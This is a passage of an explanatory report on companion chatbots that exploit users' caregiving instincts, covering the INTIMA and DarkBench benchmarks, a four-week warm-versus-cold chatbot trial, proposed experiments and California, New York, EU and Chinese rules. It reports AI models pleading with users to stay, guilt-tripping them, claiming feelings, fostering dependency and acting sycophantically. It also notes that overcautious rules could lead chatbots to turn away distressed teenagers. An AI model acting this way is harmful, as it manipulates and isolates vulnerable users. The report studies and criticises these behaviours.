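The scales also barely measure caregiving. In the interviews, five people described feelings such as guilt over neglecting the AI, and four described responding to its moods, for example by comforting it. The four parts of the final scale cover how real the relationship feels, distress at separation, confiding and romance, but none covers looking after the AI.

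The Parental Care and Tenderness scale (PCAT) measures caregiving towards children. *Mothers’ neural responses to infant faces* describes its 25 items. In 15, people rate their agreement with statements such as "When I see infants, I want to hold them". In the other ten, they rate how much tenderness they would feel in situations such as a newborn curling its hand around their finger. The items refer to children in general, so people without children can answer them.

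According to *Parenting motives*, the scale's nurturance items better predict how long people look at cute babies, and its protection items better predict restrictive parenting. *“Parental” responses to human infants (and puppy dogs)* found that nurturance was more closely linked to how people judged photographs of babies, and protection to how they judged photographs of puppies. This makes it hard to guess which would better predict how people respond to a chatbot that sounds frightened.

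The third questionnaire, the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), measures how readily people credit animals, machines and natural things with minds. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* describes its 15 main items, which people rate from 0 to 10, such as "to what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, people with higher IDAQ scores were more open to having a robot as a companion, but the scores explained only about 4% of the variation in openness. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, IDAQ scores did not predict how humanlike people found houses.

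One reason may be that the IDAQ measures considered opinions. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* contrasts it with another questionnaire about everyday intuitions, such as feeling that a computer is being deliberately awkward. Someone can feel this while firmly denying that computers have minds. If people respond socially to machines before they have time to reflect, as Reeves and Nass argued, a question about their beliefs may miss much of that response.

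For all three kinds of questionnaire, there is stronger evidence that they predict feelings and ratings than that they predict what people give up. They can help researchers find people who are likely to differ, but they can't replace a test of behaviour.

### Age, loneliness and bereavement

Younger people are more likely to use AI for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were roughly half those of a 20-year-old.

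This doesn't show that young people are more susceptible, since they may just use more new technology. The evidence on anthropomorphism is also mixed. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, younger adults scored higher than older adults on the IDAQ, a questionnaire about anthropomorphic beliefs, but older adults responded more strongly in a task that indirectly measured their reactions to apparent animal emotions. A survey of beliefs could therefore make older people look less susceptible than they are.

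Loneliness is a plausible risk factor. In the Gallup survey, the young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, but the survey didn't measure whether they were more likely to give in when a chatbot pleads.

There is even less direct evidence that bereavement makes people more susceptible. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable because they have fewer others to care for. De Freitas also suggests that adolescents may be vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control. Both ideas are reasonable, but De Freitas presents no new data on how either group responds to a chatbot's appeals.

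A person's general attachment style may also matter. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes research on people who persistently fear rejection in relationships. In Yang and Oshio's survey, attachment anxiety had almost no correlation with how often people used AI (−0.04). The two findings are compatible because frequent use isn't necessarily problematic. For example, someone who uses ChatGPT every day to write code may not be attached to it.

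### Scoring a system's replies

Researchers can measure the system's side of the interaction by sending the same messages to many models and scoring the replies. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) contains 368 such messages, based on 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship. In one, a user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. Another model, Qwen-3, rates each reply as low, medium or high on several traits. Some traits, such as claiming human feelings, agreeing too readily or prolonging the conversation, encourage companionship. Others, such as suggesting that the user talk to a friend or a professional, maintain boundaries.

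All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship. But when users mentioned problems such as loneliness or grief, Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries. A single overall score would not show this difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

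Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 still older models with 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulative design. Two of these concern social responses:

| | Average of 14 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fostering a sense of friendship to retain the user | 77% | 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 97% (Llama 3 70B) |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 76% (Mixtral 8x7B) |

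The prompts behind the 77% figure were deliberately written as requests for friendship, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model pushes closeness on users who haven't asked for it. In one prompt, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to says they could really use a friend. A kind reply may count as a dark pattern here, though many people would think a cold one worse.

Both benchmarks use language models to grade replies, because people would take far longer to read thousands of them. Kran and colleagues checked their three graders against human judgements on 1,680 examples. On friendship-seeking replies, the graders agreed with people 81% to 88% of the time.

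High agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. On sycophancy, which appeared in only 13% of replies overall, one grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with people 89% of the time. But two graders who usually answer "no" will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini's kappa was 0.27, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. Its judgements of sycophancy were therefore not much better than chance. Graders may also be biased towards models from the same company. In a test of whether models promoted their own makers' products, Gemini graded Google's models more leniently than the other two graders did.

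Using several graders helps with some of these problems. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the INTIMA measures with three models as judges and took the majority rating. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, which suggests the ratings are fairly consistent, but models with similar training could make the same mistake. Kaffee and colleagues also found that longer replies were more likely to show any of the traits, so a model that writes long replies could score as both more clingy and better at setting boundaries.

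Benchmarks can at least show trends. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior toward the user. Scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Even a perfect grader would measure only what a model writes, so measuring the effect on people requires studies with human participants.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

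Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on how a chatbot's manner affects people over time, because they changed the manner and kept the underlying model the same. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while processing it. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector. Adding it partway through processing made the model's replies more personal, humorous and emotional, and subtracting it made them more formal and impersonal.

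The researchers could vary the strength by multiplying the list of numbers by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. The method was also more robust than written instructions, which users can undo by asking a chatbot to behave differently. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, was much smaller than the leading systems of the time.

In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned British adults to one of the five strengths. They also randomly varied whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began, 91% reached the last conversation. A separate group of 1,506 talked to a model once and answered questions again a month later.

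The researchers wanted to know whether "liking" and "wanting" would diverge, as they can in addiction, when people crave something they no longer enjoy much. After each conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the model was. As a measure of wanting, they also rated each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended.

In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A company that compares chatbots in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy the warmer one a month later.

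By contrast, sadness at parting rose over the month. It rose somewhat faster with warm models and averaged 6 points higher with them. Using warm models also increased people's interest in seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points compared with using cold ones. The single conversation had no such effect a month later. People's sense that the AI understood them declined, so the growing sadness didn't come from people feeling more connected to the AI.

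Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. A benchmark that only counts companionship-seeking replies would therefore have wrongly ranked the warmest model in this trial as the most influential. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a strength of about 0.3.

The researchers also ran a small test of behaviour at the end, when they told people that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. In all, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported more sadness at parting than the others (66 points compared with 36). However, warm models did not reliably produce more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because people with the coldest model also said goodbye often.

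For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues see as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that this pattern would appear in one more person for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, and in one more for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one.

"Dependency" may be too strong a word for this pattern. The researchers sorted people only by whether each measure went up or down, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. The average rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, and sadness at losing something is milder than craving it. The trial found no difference in loneliness or mental health between people who used warm models and people who used cold ones.

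The trial has two other limits as a measure of susceptibility. Participants were paid to return each day, so the trial can't show who would have come back by choice. The steering vector also changed many things, including humour, self-disclosure and flattery, so the results can't show what a plea for care does by itself. The researchers collected data on something closer to leverage by having people discuss with the model whether to donate part of a £5 bonus. They left those results for a separate paper.

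### A two-by-two experiment

To find out whether attachment makes people more susceptible to a plea, researchers need at least four groups. Half the participants have low attachment to a chatbot and half have high attachment. Within each half, the chatbot says goodbye either neutrally or needily, at random. Suppose people then send these average numbers of extra messages:

| | Neutral farewell | Needy farewell | Effect of the plea |
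|---|---|---|---|
| Low attachment | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| High attachment | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The plea adds 2 messages in the low-attachment group and 5 in the high-attachment group. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 5 − 2 = 3, and it measures how much more susceptible the high-attachment group is. The main effect is the plea's average effect across the two groups, 3.5.

Without the neutral farewells, researchers could mistake talkativeness for susceptibility. If attached users had sent 4 messages after a neutral farewell and 6 after a needy one, the needy farewell would have added only 2 messages, the same as for everyone else. Attached users would then be more talkative but no more susceptible.

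Interactions are hard to detect because they combine four averages, each from a quarter of the participants. Suppose there are N participants and the number of messages varies from person to person with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

- for the main effect, which compares two halves: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N
- for the interaction, which combines four quarters: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

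The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Halving it takes four times as many people, because the error shrinks with the square root of N. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the error has to be halved again, which multiplies the sample by four again, to 16 times the original.

An interaction of that size would arise if the plea added 1.5 messages at low attachment and 2.5 at high attachment, making highly attached people about two-thirds more susceptible than less attached people. The farewell experiment with Jessie had roughly 390 people in its neutral and needy groups combined. If that were just enough to detect the main effect, detecting this interaction would take more than 6,000 people.

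Researchers could use fewer participants by giving each person both farewells on different days, in random order. Each person would then serve as their own comparison, which removes much of the variation between talkative and quiet people. But someone who sees through the plea on the first day may respond differently on the second.

### Testing De Freitas's two predictions

De Freitas argues that chatbots that plead with users keep them by engaging their caregiving response, and makes two predictions that could test this. The first is that making people more attached to a companion will strengthen the effect of its appeals for care. This is the interaction in the table, provided that researchers create the difference in attachment themselves. Comparing long-standing Replika users with newcomers would be easier but a weaker test, because people who stay with Replika for a year probably differ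 from others in many ways besides attachment.

Researchers could create that difference in attachment by adapting the trial by Kirk and colleagues. They could give people a moderately warm or a cold model for four weeks, check their attachment with a questionnaire, and then randomly vary the farewell. De Freitas also suggests personalisation, but giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes in the trial. Even warmth raised sadness at parting by only 6 points out of 100, so the two groups might not differ enough in attachment to show much about whether it changes the farewell's effect.

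The test would be more informative with a third farewell, Jessie's hint that it had one more thing to say, which worked through curiosity. If attachment increased the effect of the hint as much as the effect of the plea, attached people would simply be easier to keep talking. The result would support the caregiving account only if attachment increased the effect of the plea more.

De Freitas's second prediction is that when people see less of their friends after they start using a companion, feelings of responsibility and guilt towards the AI explain part of the change, even after accounting for how much comfort they get from it. Testing this requires a questionnaire on caring for an AI, which neither the EHARS nor the PCAT provides. The questionnaire might ask people whether they feel responsible for the chatbot's happiness or guilty when they leave it alone.

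Researchers could randomly assign people to a warm chatbot companion that expresses needs, an equally warm one that doesn't, or no companion. They would measure guilt and comfort after a few weeks, and time with friends some weeks later. If only the needy companion reduced time with friends, that would be good evidence that the expressed needs were responsible. Showing that guilt was the reason would be harder, because researchers can randomly assign the companion but not the guilt. People might feel guiltier about the chatbot because they were already withdrawing from their friends.

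### Separating the signal from intelligence

These experiments would not show whether a less capable AI system could have the same effect, because a capable model may also hold people's interest in other ways. To find out, researchers could have a scripted program, a small model and a leading model deliver the same needy and neutral farewells. If people sent two more messages after the needy farewell than after the neutral one with the script, and three more with the leading model, about two-thirds of the effect would not depend on the model's capability.

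Researchers should compare each system's plea to stay with a neutral farewell from the same system. People may stop talking to a scripted system sooner because it is dull, and without this comparison its plea would seem less effective than it is.

A script may also be too repetitive to build attachment, as the research on people who tired of a chatbot within three weeks suggests. Researchers could avoid this problem by letting everyone talk to the same capable model for a month, then secretly replacing it with a script just before the farewell. This would show whether intelligence is necessary to use an existing attachment. To find out whether intelligence is also necessary to create an attachment, researchers could run a separate comparison with different systems from the first day.

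Extra messages are easy to count, but they measure attention. To measure leverage, the same experiments could record what people give up, such as part of their payment, to keep the chatbot running for another week. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, students could leave the robot Nao switched on for free. A version that charged them would show how many would still leave it on.

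## How to limit this kind of influence

People can't switch off their response to distress, and few would want to, since babies depend on it. But developers can change an AI system's distress signals and the training that produces them, users can protect themselves to some extent, and lawmakers can restrict what companies do.

### Keep the warmth, remove the pleading

De Freitas proposes sorting an AI companion's features by the motives they engage. Designers would keep the features that make it a dependable source of comfort, such as constant availability and empathic replies, and remove those that exploit caregiving, namely simulated distress when the user leaves, appeals to guilt and descriptions of the companion holding the user back. De Freitas thinks attachment can be good for people, and the proposal does not aim to prevent it.

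The wellness app Flourish never used manipulative farewells in the audit, which shows that an app can do without them. But removing only the caregiving appeals could leave a more effective tactic in place. Jessie kept people longer by hinting that it had one more thing to say than by pleading that it needed them, so a company could replace the pleas with hints like this.

Chen and Hiniker offer broader advice based on their interviews. A companion should accept the end of a relationship gracefully. It should also match the user's level of intimacy, as people do when they get to know each other, and not keep raising it. One participant's chatbot had started their romance by ending an essay with thanks to "my human partner". A companion should also behave like a partner in a healthy relationship, who doesn't end every remark with a question and leaves room for the user's life outside the relationship.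 These suggestions are sensible, but Chen and Hiniker did not test them.

A ban on particular phrases would be easy to get around. When one participant mentioned wanting to leave the house and spend time with real people, her AI companion agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." A filter for guilt or distress would probably miss that reply. Filtering the chatbot's words would not have helped another participant, who wanted to quit the app Kindroid but couldn't stick to his decision because its characters waved and moved their faces as they talked.

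### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI would remove much more than pleading. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he predicted that within two to three years developers would be able to build a system that seems conscious but isn't. They would only need to give it a combination of features that already existed or soon would, such as fluent language, a distinctive personality, a long memory and apparent goals of its own.

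Suleyman argues that developers should avoid making AI systems seem conscious. Nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, so if a system with a consistent memory claims to suffer, he says, the claim will be very hard to rebut, and some people will campaign for the system's rights. He expects this to deepen political divisions and distract people from the welfare of humans and animals. Because he thinks the harm comes from the appearance of consciousness, he wants an AI to always present itself as an AI and never claim feelings such as guilt or jealousy. He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion, which the law could perhaps require.

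The prediction seems reasonable, given the campaign for GPT-4o and the users who believed their chatbots had awakened. Suleyman and De Freitas also agree that a companion can be supportive without pretending to suffer. Other parts of Suleyman's case are weaker.

He says that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if someone engineers it. That may be true of the complete system he describes, but a model can learn from novels how to plead, and Meta's chatbot began "sending love" without anyone planning it. A company therefore has to test for emotional signals, because deciding not to build them isn't enough to avoid them.

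Breaking the illusion could also harm some users. If a companion is tender one evening and stresses the next that nobody is there, the user's attachment might become more anxious. De Freitas fears that repeated updates could have the same effect. Researchers should test whether such reminders cause harm before any law requires them.

The hardest disagreement is about whether an AI could have interests of its own. Suleyman says there is "zero evidence" that today's systems are conscious and calls research on their welfare premature and dangerous. But he also says the science of detecting consciousness in machines is in its infancy, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring. If a company trained a model to deny having feelings, those denials would be as uninformative as pleas it had been trained to make. A company can stop its chatbot from pleading with customers and still let researchers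 investigate whether the chatbot has feelings.

### Stop rewarding time spent

Removing pleas from a finished chatbot achieves little if the next round of training brings them back. Developers can prevent this by not rewarding the model for minutes of use, extra messages or return visits.

Stopping the reward doesn't undo its effects. In the earlier example, 87% of farewells were sad after 20 rounds of training. If the developer then dropped the reward, the share would stay at 87%, because nothing would favour cheerful farewells. Returning to the original 50% would take another 20 rounds with an equally strong penalty on sad farewells.

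Some evidence suggests that changing the reward works. Meta's chatbot did not pick up its goodbye habit in the same way when hearts counted for less in the reward. But a company can stop training on engagement and still select for it when choosing which version to release, as OpenAI seems to have done with the flattering version HH. A flat monthly fee also gives a company less reason to prolong each chat than a charge for extra messages does, although the company will still want customers to renew.

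Anthropic and OpenAI both instruct their models, in published documents, not to foster unhealthy reliance. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is engaging". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping that person find other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties to its Model Spec, instructing models to avoid contributing to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

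Both documents allow for warmth, as De Freitas recommends. But written instructions alone are not enough. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Such documents are useful mainly if developers check each new version of a model against them.

### Reminders, warnings and breaks

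Telling people they are dealing with an AI can have a large effect if they would otherwise take it for a person. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls made by a chatbot with a human-sounding voice. Customers bought about 80% less often if the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin and colleagues found that a message made people feel less heard when they learned an AI had written it.

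Companion users usually know from the start that they are talking to an AI. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants sent his companion photos of the terrible staff meals at work, and she replied that she wished she could cook for him. He said they both knew she was virtual, but he was "deeply, deeply moved". Another participant, who felt lonely while travelling, sent her companion a photo of where she was. The companion recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew he had made this up, but at that moment she no longer felt lonely.

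These are only two people's accounts, but they show why a reminder may fail. Neither person had a false belief for it to correct.

Reminders might also do harm. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could distress people who are already isolated. They also point out that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more. The paper doesn't test these claims experimentally. To do so, researchers could randomly assign regular users of companion chatbots to receive reminders or none for a month, then compare their attachment, mood and time spent with other people.

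The timing of reminders is also a problem. Several laws require one every three hours during continuous use, a threshold that someone who chats for an hour every morning, afternoon and evening would never reach. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, conversations lasted only five to ten minutes each, yet people became sadder at parting over the course of a month. A reminder when the user says goodbye would come closer to the moment when a plea to stay can affect the user.

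Warning people about specific tactics may not help much either. Readers who saw through Jessie's hint were no more inclined to give up the app.

Practical barriers look more promising because they don't depend on the user resisting in the moment. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend, her AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. Turning off notifications would have blocked these messages. Asking a companion to change is less reliable. Another participant told hers to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised but then started again. Controls therefore work better as settings outside the conversation, where they don't depend on how the companion responds.

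There is less evidence about breaks. A two-week break had encouraging results in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but few participants used AI mainly for company, and a short pause in a long chat may do much less.

### What state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply that test. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

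For users of all ages, companies must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of the bill would have done more to limit the signals themselves. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Trade groups for technology companies opposed the bill. The clause was still in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it, but it is not in the final law.

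New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), companies must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and again at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. The rule covers adults as well as children and applies even if nobody would be misled. New York also requires a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

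California went much further for children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

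- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- asking for purchases or gifts as a condition of keeping the relationship going

By default, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications off. Memory of earlier conversations is also off, but companies with adequate safeguards may turn it on for users aged 16 and over. Otherwise, only a parent can change these settings. Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and large companies will need independent audits.

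| | SB 243 | New York | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must tell adults it is an AI | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Yes | No separate rule for adults |
| Repeats the reminder | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours, for everyone | Periodically, for children |
| Bars discouraging a break | No | No | Yes, with children |
| Bars claims of emotion | No | No | Yes, with children |
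| Main duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 July 2027 |

According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), California's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's rules for minors, but most of its own duties begin six months later. During those months, a company would apparently have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break.

Some of the new rules have better evidence than others. The farewell experiments support the rule against discouraging breaks, at least as a way to stop chatbots from prolonging conversations. The case for turning off memory to limit attachment is weaker. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to most outcomes, though the participants were adults.

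### Europe, China and the US government

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended the distortion, because the ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective.

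The article separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't mention loneliness or bereavement, so someone who complained that a chatbot exploited either would have to argue that the condition counts as a social situation.

China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like interactive AI. The rules would bar companies from designing these services with the goal of replacing social contact or causing addiction. Companies would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and companion services could not obstruct users who wanted to leave.

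In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. The next month, a bill introduced in the Senate, the GUARD Act, proposed banning AI companions for minors. But the federal government has also challenged state regulation of AI in general. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. The order has less power to override those laws than an act of Congress would.

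### Why a ban on deception can miss the signal

Laws against deception work well when a company profits from a false belief. Chen and Hiniker give the example of the dating company Match Group, which got people to subscribe by notifying them about fake admirers. People paid because they believed someone real was interested in them. The Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent order that restricted the company's deceptive advertising and made subscriptions easier to cancel.

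A companion chatbot can say "I'll be lonely if you go" under a label stating that it is an AI with no feelings. The user may believe the label and stay anyway, just as a cat owner gets up for a cat they know has already eaten. The company can then argue that it told the truth and the user made an informed choice.

Article 5 avoids part of this problem, because it covers manipulative techniques as well as deceptive ones. But a court would have to find that the plea had impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. A single plea may take up half a minute of the user's time. Any serious harm would probably build up over months, and it would be difficult to show how much of it the pleas had caused.

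Chen and Hiniker define "relationship-based deceptive patterns" as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that people serve the product's interests over their own. Despite the name, this definition does not require false beliefs, so it would include a plea that deceives nobody.

A law could apply the same idea by regulating what a chatbot does when someone tries to leave. The Chinese draft and Adam's Law both do this to some extent, and a regulator could check compliance by sending a chatbot many goodbyes and reading its replies. Some replies would still be hard to judge. One participant's companion told him to enjoy his day at school and said it wanted to hear all about it that evening. A loving parent might say this, but a company might also design a chatbot to say it so that he comes back.

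### Objections to restriction

Some adults enjoy role-playing with an AI companion that acts needy or jealous, and a government that forbids this is interfering with a private fantasy. This is a serious objection to banning emotional characters altogether. It is a weaker objection to a rule about how characters respond when a user leaves, because a user who says goodbye has already stated what they want.

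Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what they want to want. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette but also wish to quit. An AI companion that gives users whatever they ask for in the moment satisfies only the first kind of want. Companies could respect both by letting adults choose a clingy character in advance and including an exit button that ends the conversation without a reply from the character.

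Rules for children can affect adults too. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. So adults may have to choose between proving their age and using a chatbot that can't say it loves them. The law may also cover some general assistants, because it defines a companion by what a system can do rather than how a company markets it.

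Another objection is that restrictions could take away something that helps people. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, had an AI companion that claimed it was autistic too and had had similar trouble with its family. He said it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. According to a California Legislature analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed an earlier California bill on chatbots for children. He said the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it.

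Knox and colleagues suggest comparing an AI companion with both no companion and a better-designed one. A companion that relieves loneliness but makes its user feel guilty about leaving may be better than none but worse than one that relieves loneliness without the guilt. Such benefits are a good reason to keep companions available, but they don't justify pleading with users to stay unless the pleading produces them.

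Badly drafted or overcautious rules could still do damage. Adam's Law bars chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. Encouraging reliance is different from giving support, but a company worried about lawsuits might ignore the difference and have its chatbot turn away any teenager who mentions feeling sad, including some who have told nobody else.

Finally, changing a companion can hurt people already attached to it. De Freitas lists abrupt updates among the features designers should remove, and a well-meant safety rule could cause the same kind of grief as Replika's 2023 update. If companies wait until 1 July 2027 to switch off memory for their existing child users, many children could find on the same day that their companion has no memory of them.

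Companies could reduce this harm by giving notice, introducing changes gradually and letting people keep their old conversations. They could also make the changes in new characters first, so that fewer people bond with a needy companion. If a companion has to be retired, designers might write an ending in which it no longer needs the user, like the Tamagotchi that grew up and left home.
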